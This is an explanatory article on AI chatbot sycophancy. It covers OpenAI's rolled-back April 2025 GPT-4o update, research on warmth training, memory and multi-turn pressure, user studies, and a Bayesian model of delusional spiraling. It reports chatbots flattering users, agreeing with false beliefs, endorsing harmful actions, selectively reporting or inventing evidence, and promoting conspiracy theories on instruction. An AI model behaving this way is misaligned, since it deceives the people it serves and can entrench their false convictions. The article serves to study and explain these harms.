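OpenAI trains its models using several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In an early assessment, the company said it believed the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

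Thumbs ratings may miss the later effects of a flattering reply, such as a failed business or a poorly received wedding speech, because users press the button seconds after reading it. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that GPT‑4o's replies became "overly supportive but disingenuous".

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before release. Its automated tests, which covered subjects such as maths, coding and general chat, gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives different users different versions, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. The only warning came from staff who talked to the model at length, some of whom said that it "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and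 style than about sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

Users complained immediately. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), recounts that ChatGPT was telling people they were geniuses and, when someone asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, replied that it "has potential". OpenAI said the model was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions".

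By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided the update was a failure. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It also promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

The restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic, so the rollback did not end the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly admitted that more than one recent update had left ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept the March version to avoid losing gains in maths, science and coding. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

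### Training for warmth

A developer can also make a chatbot more sycophantic by making it friendlier, without using any ratings. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o make 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations warmer without changing their content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then compared each with its original version on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories.

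The original models got 4% to 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. In one example, a user says he feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model tells him it is a sphere, while the warm model says it is sorry he feels that way and agrees that the Earth is flat.

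To check whether any retraining would have done this damage, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models also performed about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception, so they had not generally become less capable. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

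A likely explanation is that, in the text models learn from, people comforting a friend often soften the truth, so a model that learns to sound warm may also learn to do this. Ibrahim and colleagues do not claim that every way of making a chatbot friendly has this effect, and they suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. They also acknowledge that people may rarely combine sadness, a false belief and a factual question in one message, in which case the experiments would overstate the risk in ordinary use.

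### Long conversations and memory

Tests that stop after one reply miss most sycophantic failures. *FIGS* (2026), a test designed to measure sycophancy without penalising empathy, uses five-reply conversations. Only 6% of the sycophantic failures, and 1% of the most serious ones, came in the first reply, while 57% of all sycophantic failures came in the last two. This is partly due to the test's design, since a chatbot cannot give way to pressure before the user applies any. Even five replies is very short compared with conversations like Wan's. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) also used five-turn dialogues, but *SPINE* (2026) extends the pressure to 25 turns, with each challenge written in response to the chatbot's previous reply.

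In a long conversation, the user's opinions and the chatbot's own past praise are part of the input for each new reply. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 American students used a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks, sending about 90 messages each. The researchers then asked several models for advice on personal disputes, with and without these conversations as context, and measured how often the advice found no fault with the person asking.

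The largest increases came from memory profiles, which are short summaries of what a chatbot has learned about a user. With a profile, this kind of agreement rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. It did not change significantly for GPT 5.1. Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable with the full conversations but not with the profiles.

In tests of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that personal content in a conversation increased inappropriate agreement, but length alone did not. They gave each model a single message that invited such agreement, sometimes preceded by other material. A one-paragraph profile of the invented user raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. Long conversations that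 revealed a person's character and opinions raised agreement by about 2 points, while a long run of unrelated maths, science and coding questions slightly reduced it.

The models also agreed inappropriately more often with users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement. Without any profile, they did so for 34% of messages from these users, compared with 14% from users who seemed open to correction. If real conversations follow the same pattern, chatbots will be least likely to challenge the people who are most sure of a false idea.

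These percentages come from benchmark messages and invented users, so they don't measure how often memory distorts replies in everyday use. After the April update, OpenAI said it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

### Do companies want chatbots to flatter?

Some critics say companies make chatbots flattering on purpose, to keep people using them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, told The New York Times in June 2025 that to a corporation, a person slowly going insane "looks like an additional monthly user" (excerpted in Longreads, 2025).

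OpenAI has a commercial reason to want people to return. It needs billions of dollars from investors to pay for staff, chips and data centres, and it has to show them a growing number of users and subscribers. Longer conversations don't necessarily earn it more money, since a subscriber on a flat fee pays the same however much she types, while the company pays for the computing power used in each reply. The incentive is mainly to be the chatbot that people come back to, and flattery may help with that.

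Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke anonymously. The reporters write that by April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure of success. Engineers had made many candidate versions of the April update. The version that won in A/B testing was called HH internally, and according to four employees, users who received it were more likely to come back daily. OpenAI released HH even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly.

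OpenAI disputes that it is trying to hook people. Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company builds ChatGPT "to help users thrive and reach their goals" and tracks whether they return because this shows the product is "useful enough to come back to". The company calls its aim "healthy engagement".

According to the reporting, OpenAI measured how often people returned and released a version that did well on this measure, despite a warning from its own staff. The reporting doesn't establish deliberate manipulation. Choosing the version users like best can favour agreement, just as selection during training can, even if nobody at the company wants a chatbot that flatters. Gretchen Krueger, who used to work on policy research at OpenAI, argues that the company had notice of the risks of training chatbots to keep people coming back. She told the Times that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable,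 it was foreseen". This evidence concerns only OpenAI, so it doesn't establish what happened at other companies.

OpenAI later acted both to reduce flattery and to increase use. It withdrew HH within days, and in August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users complained that the new model was cold. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told all staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

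## What does flattery do to ordinary users?

Researchers have tested flattering chatbots on several thousand people who were not in crisis. A single conversation can leave people more convinced that they are right, and they often like and trust the flattering chatbot more than one that disagrees with them. The effects look smaller when researchers compare flattery with neutral advice instead of criticism, and obvious flattery can put people off.

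### Taking the user's side

Personal disputes have no objectively correct answer, so *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) compared LLMs' judgements with other people's. On the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was at fault. The researchers took 2,000 posts where readers had found the poster at fault and asked 11 LLMs to judge the same disputes. On average, the models cleared the poster in 51% of cases.

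That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because readers had blamed the poster in every case, so a model answering at random would also have cleared about half of the posters. The comparison with human advisers is better evidence. On open-ended advice questions, the models affirmed the person asking 48% more than humans did, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. They also endorsed harmful or dishonest actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, in 47% of the replies that clearly took a side. A typical model gave about 1,400 such replies out of more than 6,000.

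Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments to see how such replies affect people. In one, 804 people read a dispute from the forum and imagined themselves as the poster. Each then read a randomly chosen AI reply that said they were either in the right or in the wrong. In the other, 800 people recalled a conflict of their own, such as a time they had excluded someone, and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers gave the chatbot hidden instructions to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. Random assignment should have made the groups alike at the start, so later differences between them probably came from the AI's replies.

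The table gives the average rating in the flattered group relative to the criticised group.

| Rating | Imagined dispute | Own dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Quality of the replies | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Trust in the chatbot's competence | 6% higher | 8% higher |
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | 6% higher | 9% higher |
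| Likelihood of using it again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

People who discussed their own dispute with a flattering chatbot believed more strongly that they were right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, than people who received less flattering replies. They were also less willing to apologise, make amends or change their own behaviour, by about half a point. This may be partly because the flattering replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. A friendlier tone made no difference to how people judged the dispute. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* was published in *Science* in 2026 with a third experiment. That version covers 2,405 participants and has the same overall result.

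The experiment with live conversations compared a flattering chatbot with a critical one and had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may have come from the criticism. Someone who was already fairly sure of himself might have been unaffected by the flattery but felt guilty after the criticism.

### Three weeks of flattery

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), a team that included Cheng and Lee, added the missing comparison in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They tested a flattering version of GPT-4o against a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking a side. The 1,099 participants each had one conversation about a conflict. Those who used the flattering version were no more likely to blame the other person than those who used the neutral one, and no worse at taking that person's perspective. The researchers asked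 different questions from Cheng and colleagues, so their result does not overturn the earlier one, but it does suggest that criticism accounted for part of the earlier effect.

In their longest experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. They asked those with a chatbot to hold 12 conversations over three weeks. They included topics such as ending a friendship and neglecting sleep because uncritical support could do harm there.

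By the end, people with the flattering chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family. The gap between those two inclinations was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale. The flattered group was also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, with an average rating of 5.51 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. Both effects were small, with a Cohen's d of about 0.2, which means the groups' averages differed by about a fifth of the typical spread of individual scores. With a difference of that size, about 58% of the neutral group would be more satisfied than the average person in the flattered group.

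People with the flattering chatbot spent as much time with others as the neutral group did. They were no less humble about their opinions, did not feel significantly more certain of their views, and did not rate themselves more highly against the average person. But they felt increasingly understood by the chatbot over the weeks, although it kept no memory of earlier conversations. They felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives, and the researchers' analysis links the drop in satisfaction to this narrowing gap. On this account, people found their friends less satisfying because they compared them with a chatbot that listened without effort, not because their friends had become worse company.

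### Politics and self-image

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four LLMs in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. They asked people for their views on subjects such as gun control and how certain they were, then randomly assigned them to a chatbot (Tech Policy Press, *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*). Chatbots instructed to validate the user made people more extreme in their views and more certain of them (Particle.news, *New Studies Find Sycophantic Chatbots Boost User Certainty as Disempowerment Cases Rise*). People also rated themselves higher on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Chatbots that disagreed made the conversation less enjoyable but did not make people's views more moderate.

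The effect on self-image conflicts with the three-week study, where flattery did not significantly change how people compared themselves with the average person. The topics may explain the difference, since one study used political arguments and the other personal dilemmas. A boost to self-esteem may also fade within days, so that a questionnaire at the end of a conversation would detect it but one at the end of three weeks would not. The work by Rathje and colleagues had not been peer reviewed when PsyPost described it in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*.

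### Beginners with a wrong idea

Opinions about a quarrel or gun control are hard to mark as right or wrong, but *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) tested flattery on a task with a measurable result. In the study, 24 undergraduates tried to repair two machine-learning programs, each with four planted errors. They used a flattering chatbot for one program and a more corrective chatbot for the other. Before starting, they wrote down what they thought was wrong, so that they would bring their own theories to the conversation.

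Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in the program's performance with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the flattering one, which was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. They asked the flattering chatbot about as many questions based on mistaken ideas as they asked the corrective one, and relied on both to a similar degree, but the chatbots replied differently. One student suggested a wrong cause to the flattering chatbot, received code based on it, and spent several more messages trying to make that irrelevant code run. The student said afterwards, "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot."

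The study's design partly explains the size of the gap. A hidden program compared each student's message with the answer key and passed any misconceptions it found to the chatbot, so the corrective chatbot was better informed than an ordinary one would be. Correction also didn't always work. One student kept insisting that a program was not overfitting (fitting its training examples too closely to work on new ones), ignored the chatbot's correct advice, and later rated the chatbot as unreliable.

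### Why flattery can pass for good judgement

Of the 24 students, 17 did not notice that one chatbot was more agreeable than the other. They rated the two as about equally helpful and reliable. Some noticed that the flattering chatbot had offered fewer ideas, but blamed themselves for asking poor questions. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people used words like "objective" and "fair" about as often for the flattering chatbot as for the critical one.

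Users can recognise undeserved agreement only if they already doubt their own account of events. Suppose a woman is convinced that her brother insulted her at dinner, and she asks a chatbot for an impartial view. If it agrees with her, she has no reason to suspect flattery, because she would expect an impartial judge to agree too. If it defends her brother, she may well conclude that it has misunderstood.

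People also value things other than accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try three unlabeled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, and choose which to continue with. They chose the flattering one 54.6% of the time. People who picked it tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice, and those who picked the challenging chatbot more often praised its objectivity. Many participants apparently knew roughly what they were choosing.

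### When people notice

Flattery can backfire when it is obvious. In *Flattering to Deceive*, Carro (2024) asked 100 people three factual questions, such as the month Napoleon died. Half had standard ChatGPT to help them, and half had a version instructed to agree with whatever they guessed. After the first question, they could stop using the chatbot. With standard ChatGPT, 47 of 50 people followed its answers throughout, compared with 29 of 50 with the agreeable version.

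Carro showed only some participants the correct answers, to find out whether people disliked the agreement itself or just being wrong. In the agreeable group, trust scores fell significantly among those who saw the answers but not among those who did not. Yet 15 of the 16 people who followed the agreeable version throughout without seeing the answers said afterwards that its replies were unreliable. Carro acknowledges that the flattery was highly exaggerated, and many participants attributed it to the special instructions or the customised version.

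A chatbot's agreement may be more convincing without compliments. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people discuss driverless cars with one of four chatbots. Two praised the user and two kept a neutral tone. Within each pair, one adopted the user's opinion and the other kept giving both sides. When the chatbot praised them, people found it less authentic if it adopted their opinion (3.55 out of 7) than if it gave both sides (4.03). When it kept a neutral tone, they found it more authentic if it adopted their opinion (4.09) than if it gave both sides (3.71). These differences are modest, but perceived authenticity was linked to trust.

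Some people learn to look for flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who test it with deliberately flawed arguments, compare its answers with other chatbots' answers, or ignore the praise. But noticing flattery doesn't necessarily stop it, and one student in the study by Bo and colleagues said ChatGPT kept validating even after they changed its settings to put honesty before validation.

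### Changing minds in either direction

Conversation with a chatbot can also correct a false belief. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that people believed less strongly in a conspiracy theory after an LLM argued against it with evidence. The finding surprised many people because conspiracy beliefs are often thought to be immune to argument.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) later tested whether the method depends on the truth. The researchers asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each person to an LLM that argued for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing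 for it raised belief by 13.6. Standard GPT-4o produced similar shifts in both directions. One participant's confidence that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% before the conversation to 99% after it.

That participant's confidence fell to 10% when a second conversation corrected the false claims. On average, corrections in the first experiment also left people believing the theory less than they had at the start. Belief fell by at least 40 points for about 16% of people when the model argued against a theory, and rose by at least that much for 7% when it argued in favour.

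Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, but about as effective at debunking them as before. It could still mislead people somewhat by presenting selected true facts without their context. Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly followed instructions to promote a theory and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually didn't follow the instruction and argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14 points.

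These models had instructions to argue for one side, whereas a flattering chatbot agrees with the user, so it would tend to strengthen whatever the user already believes, true or false. The experiments don't measure this directly, because the researchers deliberately chose theories that participants were unsure about. Researchers have also used mathematical models to study how repeated agreement might build up into certainty.

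### From a shifted opinion to a ruined life

The people in these experiments spent little time with the chatbots. Conversations in the study by Sun and Wang lasted about six minutes on average. Participants in the three-week experiment were limited to 20 turns in each of 12 conversations, or 240 in all. By comparison, Bowen Wan was sending ChatGPT more than 1,500 messages a week.

The outcomes were also mostly answers to questionnaires. Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they should apologise, and saying so is easier than apologising. To avoid causing distress, the researchers also chose fairly minor conflicts. Costello and colleagues corrected the chatbot's false claims before people left the experiment. These precautions are proper, but they mean that researchers will not observe a participant's descent into a breakdown in experiments of this kind.

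Ibrahim and colleagues argue that small effects could still matter across hundreds of millions of users. That is a reasonable concern about loneliness or stubbornness, which can increase slightly in many people, but a small average effect reveals little about rare disasters. An average drop of 0.19 points in social satisfaction could mean that nearly everyone felt slightly less satisfied, or that one person in twenty dropped by almost four points and nobody else changed. The researchers found no sign that the effects were concentrated among people with weak social ties or a strong prior trust in AI, but neither measures mental illness. If flattery pushed one user in 10,000 into a delusion, a trial with 1,364 people would probably include no cases.

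## How can repeated agreement produce a false conviction?

A person can reason soundly and still become certain of a falsehood if a chatbot keeps supplying evidence for whatever she suspects and she takes that evidence at face value. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model of a conversation to show how this could happen. The user in the model is "Bayesian", which means that she changes her beliefs exactly as much as probability theory requires, given what she assumes about the source of her evidence.

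### A conversation in four steps

The model concerns a single question with two possible answers. In the example that Chandra and colleagues give, the question is whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and the truth is that they are safe. The user starts out undecided, at 50%. Each round of conversation then has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, which she picks at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she has a 70% chance of saying so.
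2. The bot draws two relevant facts, such as news headlines, which the user doesn't see. Because vaccines are safe, each fact has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards safety and a 2/5 chance of pointing towards danger. If vaccines were dangerous, the two chances would be the other way round.
3. The bot tells the user about one of the facts.
4. The user updates her belief, and the next round begins.

In an impartial reply in step 3, the bot truthfully reports one of the two facts, chosen at random. In a sycophantic reply, it reports whatever would most strengthen the opinion the user has just stated, inventing it if necessary. The sycophancy rate, π, is the probability that a reply is sycophantic rather than impartial. The bot supports whichever opinion the user states, so it is not designed to persuade anyone that vaccines are dangerous.

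The effect on the user is easiest to follow in odds. The odds of a view are the probability that it is right divided by the probability that it is wrong, so a belief of 50% has odds of 1, and a belief of 99% has odds of 99. Bayes' rule gives

new odds = old odds × P(fact if the view is right) / P(fact if the view is wrong)

Suppose the bot reports that a child had a severe allergic reaction to a flu shot. In the model, such a fact has a probability of 3/5 if vaccines are dangerous and 2/5 if they are safe, so hearing it multiplies the odds of the false view by 1.5. That moves an undecided user only from 50% to 60%. A reassuring fact divides the odds by 1.5, so one of each leaves her where she started. But if the alarming facts outnumber the reassuring ones by 11, the odds reach about 86 to 1, or a belief of 98.9%. One more alarming fact raises them to about 130 to 1, or 99.2%.

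Chandra and colleagues define a "catastrophic delusional spiral" as a case where the user becomes at least 99% sure of the false view. They chose this threshold to represent the point where someone might act on the belief, for instance by cancelling a vaccination.

### How true facts can mislead

A bot that invents evidence can obviously mislead people. Chandra and colleagues therefore also modelled a truthful sycophant, which reports only real facts but picks the one that best supports the user's opinion. The percentages in the next two paragraphs are calculated from the model's settings and are not results they report.

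When a user says that vaccines are dangerous, an impartial bot gives her a fact that supports this view 40% of the time. A truthful sycophant with two facts to choose from gives her a supporting fact unless both point towards safety, which happens 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). It therefore supports the false view 64% of the time. When she says that vaccines are safe, it reports an alarming fact only if both facts are alarming, which happens 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4).

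An undecided user voices each opinion half the time, so on average she hears an alarming fact in 40% of rounds, just as she would from an impartial bot. But if she is 90% sure that vaccines are dangerous and every reply is sycophantic, 59% of the facts she hears will be alarming. Once her belief passes about 71%, the facts tend to take her further from the truth instead of bringing her back towards it. Hearing three more alarming facts than reassuring ones early on is enough to push her past that point. Every fact she hears is real, but she wrongly assumes that the bot picked them at random.

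### What the simulations found

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each at every value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. The first simulated user was trusting and assumed that every reply was impartial. When the replies were impartial, she rarely spiralled, though an unlucky run of facts could still mislead her. When the bot could invent facts, the rate of catastrophic spirals was significantly higher even at π = 0.1, and it reached one half at π = 1. At π = 1, the replies contained no information about vaccines, so the user was as likely to become certain of the wrong answer as of the right one.

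To separate the effect of flattery from that of falsehood, the researchers also simulated a bot that made random claims regardless of the user's opinion. It caused spirals too, but fewer than the sycophantic bot at every value of π above 0. Random errors often cancel out, but a sycophantic bot's errors build on one another because they follow the user's opinion.

They then tried two remedies, separately and together. One was to make the bot truthful, and the other was to warn the user that it might be sycophantic, without telling her how often. The table shows how the rate of catastrophic spirals changed with π.

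| | Trusting user | Warned user |
|---|---|---|
| Bot that can invent facts | Rises with π to one half | Much lower; significantly raised from π = 0.1 to 0.5, then declines from about 0.6 |
| Truthful bot | Lower than with invented facts, but still rises with π | Lower than for a trusting user, but still rises with π |

Both remedies helped, but neither removed the danger.

### Why moderate flattery works best on a warned user

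A user who has been warned about sycophancy has to judge both whether vaccines are dangerous and how sycophantic the bot is. If the bot keeps agreeing with her that vaccines are dangerous, either she is right or it is flattering her.

If the bot can invent facts, a user can detect constant flattery. If she says "dangerous" in one round and "safe" in the next, and the bot supports her both times, she soon learns to ignore it. If she worked out that π was 0.9, an agreeing reply would multiply the odds of her view by only 1.02, compared with 1.5 for a trusting user (again calculated from the model). At π = 0.1, most replies would be honest and she would have little flattery to detect. Moderate sycophancy is more dangerous because the bot disagrees often enough to seem worth listening to, while its flattery still biases the evidence she receives.

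For the truthful bot, however, the rate keeps rising with π, because even at π = 1 the bot often has to report something unwelcome, which makes its flattery harder to notice. Chandra and colleagues found that a truthful sycophant misled warned users more effectively than one that invented facts, but did less harm to trusting users.

The remaining danger to a warned user is small in absolute terms. She has a correct description of how the bot works, so her confidence is calibrated across all the bots she considers possible. When she is 99% sure, she is wrong about 1% of the time. If every value of π is equally likely, then by a standard result in probability theory, no more than about 1% of her conversations can end in a catastrophic spiral. The rate can be higher at some values of π, but only if it is lower at others.

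Chandra and colleagues reply that small increases matter when a product has a billion users, because 0.1% of them is a million people. That is true of real rates of harm, but the rates in the simulations depend on settings the researchers chose as plausible, so we can't multiply them by the number of ChatGPT users to estimate how many people are harmed.

### An experiment with number puzzles

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, reached a similar theoretical result and then tested it on people. In their analysis, a chatbot generates examples as if the user's current guess were true, and the user treats them as independent evidence. They prove that this moves users no closer to the truth on average. Suppose 100 people are each undecided between two answers. After a long conversation with such a chatbot, about 50 would be nearly certain of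 one answer and about 50 nearly certain of the other, so the average belief in each answer would still be 50%.

In the experiment, 557 people tried to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but the sequence can easily suggest a narrower one, such as "numbers that go up by two". Over three rounds, participants stated their guess, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and received another sequence from a chatbot. Someone who had guessed "up by two" might get 8-10-12 from a chatbot instructed to confirm guesses, or 2-8-14 from one instructed to challenge them. A third chatbot gave random sequences of even numbers. A fourth, standard GPT-5.1, had no instructions about which sequences to choose.

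Of the people who saw random sequences, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 8.4% of those with the confirming chatbot and 5.9% of those with standard GPT-5.1. Confidence rose by 9.5 points with the confirming chatbot and by 5.4 with the standard one, but fell by 56.8 with random sequences. Most people in the random group still had not found the rule, so they had good reason to be less confident. The standard chatbot raised confidence only slightly, and mainly kept people from seeing the examples that would have made them doubt their guess.

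This is good evidence that biased selection can mislead people even when every example is valid, as with the truthful sycophant. Praise was not necessary either. A fifth chatbot, told to make people feel intelligent and correct, had a discovery rate of 11.8%, higher than the standard chatbot's. But the task took about five minutes, and nobody had a personal stake in the answer. People in the random group were also more likely to leave before giving a final confidence rating (16.1%, versus 1.8% in the confirming group), which could have affected the comparison.

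### What the Bayesian model leaves out

The model by Chandra and colleagues covers only one question with two possible answers, whereas a real conversation can begin with a question about mathematics and branch into a new physical theory, a secret mission and a plot to suppress it. The simulated user also has no job and no feelings about the bot, never consults another source or gets bored, and never hopes that a particular answer is true.

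Chandra and colleagues argue that if even an ideal reasoner can spiral, it should be no surprise that people can. The argument reasonably suggests that people can spiral, but it does not show that they are always more vulnerable than an ideal reasoner. The trusting user reasons perfectly from the false assumption that the bot is impartial. A less logical person who generally distrusts machines, or who ends the conversation early, may be safer.

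The value of π, the chance that a reply selects or invents evidence to please the user, is also uncertain. Chandra and colleagues suggest 50% to 70% as a rough estimate for current chatbots, based on a 2025 benchmark called SycEval. According to Batista and Griffiths, that benchmark found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases, but models abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in only 14.7%. Neither of these figures measures quite the same thing as π.

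Finally, the simulated user never has a delusion in the clinical sense, because her belief is not fixed. She goes from 50% to 99% confidence after receiving 12 more alarming facts than reassuring ones, and another 12 reassuring facts would return her to 50%. The model shows how sycophancy can lead a rational person to a false conviction, but it does not show how often this happens or why a person keeps a belief when the evidence turns against it.

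### Technological folie à deux

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop that depends more on human psychology. Psychiatrists traditionally used the term *folie à deux* ("madness of two") when a person with psychosis passed a delusion on to someone close to them. The paper applies it to a user and a chatbot that reinforce the same false belief. Two of the researchers, who also treat patients in Britain, report seeing similar dynamics in people who used chatbots heavily while developing psychosis or mania.

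In Chandra's model, the bot's sycophancy rate stays the same throughout the conversation, but in the account by Dohnány and colleagues, the chatbot's behaviour also changes, because each reply depends on the conversation so far. A user mentions a suspicion, the chatbot treats it as reasonable, and she then states it more firmly, which makes an even more suspicious reply likely. People contribute to the loop by favouring evidence that fits what they already believe or want to believe, and by treating the chatbot as someone who understands them. Dohnány and colleagues call the result an "echo chamber of one".

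They illustrated the loop with 300 simulated conversations in which the language model GPT-4o-mini played both the user and the chatbot. Each began with the user wondering whether colleagues had deliberately left her out of a lunch. The researchers varied how paranoid the simulated user was and how the chatbot tended to respond, and another copy of the model rated each message for paranoia from 1 to 10. More paranoid messages from either side predicted more paranoid replies from the other, and the link was stronger from user to chatbot (regression coefficient 0.52) than from chatbot to user (0.37).

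The simulation involved no human participants, and its simulated users were instructed to express paranoia. It shows that two copies of a language model can escalate each other's text, but it is weak evidence about human beliefs. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) looked for the loop in real chat logs from 19 people who had experienced delusions. A statistical model in which the user and chatbot influenced each other fitted the logs better than one in which the chatbot only echoed the user, although such data cannot prove that the chatbot caused anything. The strongest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones, so a chatbot may keep a delusion going partly by staying consistent with itself.

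Dohnány and colleagues think the loop could affect anyone, but expect it to be more dangerous for people with certain mental illnesses. Some people with psychosis form confident beliefs on very little evidence, which researchers call "jumping to conclusions". In Chandra's model, if each alarming fact tripled the odds instead of multiplying them by 1.5, an undecided user would pass 99% confidence after a net five facts instead of 12. Mental illness can also leave people isolated, with fewer chances to check an idea with someone else. Dohnány and colleagues describe much of their account as speculative and do not know how common the loop is.

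Nielsen and Osler (2026) criticize the name in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*. They point out that in the traditional diagnosis the person who passes on the delusion is psychotic, whereas a chatbot has no mind that could be ill. Dohnány and colleagues partly anticipate this objection by saying they use words like "belief" only as shorthand for the role a chatbot plays. The name is best understood as a metaphor for the loop, not as a diagnosis of the person or the chatbot.

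### Epistemic drift

In a 2025 preprint, *Delusions by design?*, King's College London psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and his colleagues examined 17 cases from press reports, according to Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*. A later version, published in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2026, uses the term "epistemic drift", defined in a passage quoted by Nielsen and Osler as a "progressive weakening of confidence in shared reality or accepted knowledge structures".

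A person drifting in this way changes her mind about whom to believe, as well as about particular facts. She might begin by asking a chatbot about a medical study and comparing its answer with her doctor's. Months later, she may think the doctor hasn't seen what she and the chatbot have worked out together, and stop asking him.

A small addition to Chandra's model shows why this would be dangerous. Suppose the user hears two facts from impartial friends for every fact from a truthful bot that always flatters her. Even if she is almost certain that vaccines are dangerous, only about 48% of the facts she hears will be alarming. On average, the evidence will lead her back towards the truth, however strong her false belief. But this happens only if she gives her friends' facts the same weight as the bot's. If she stops listening to her friends, the share of alarming facts rises to about 64%,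 and the evidence again strengthens her belief.

Epistemic drift may therefore help explain how a false belief becomes fixed, which the original model cannot do. So far, though, it mainly describes a pattern in cases that journalists found newsworthy. Such cases can suggest what to look for, but they do not show how often people drift or whether the loss of trust comes before or after the false belief.

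### Existential drift

Nielsen and Osler, philosophers at the universities of Copenhagen and Exeter, argue that all these accounts focus too narrowly on beliefs. They work in phenomenology, the philosophical study of the structure of experience. In their view, sustained conversation with a chatbot may gradually change a person's sense of what is real and ordinary, even if she doesn't adopt any false beliefs. They call this "existential drift".

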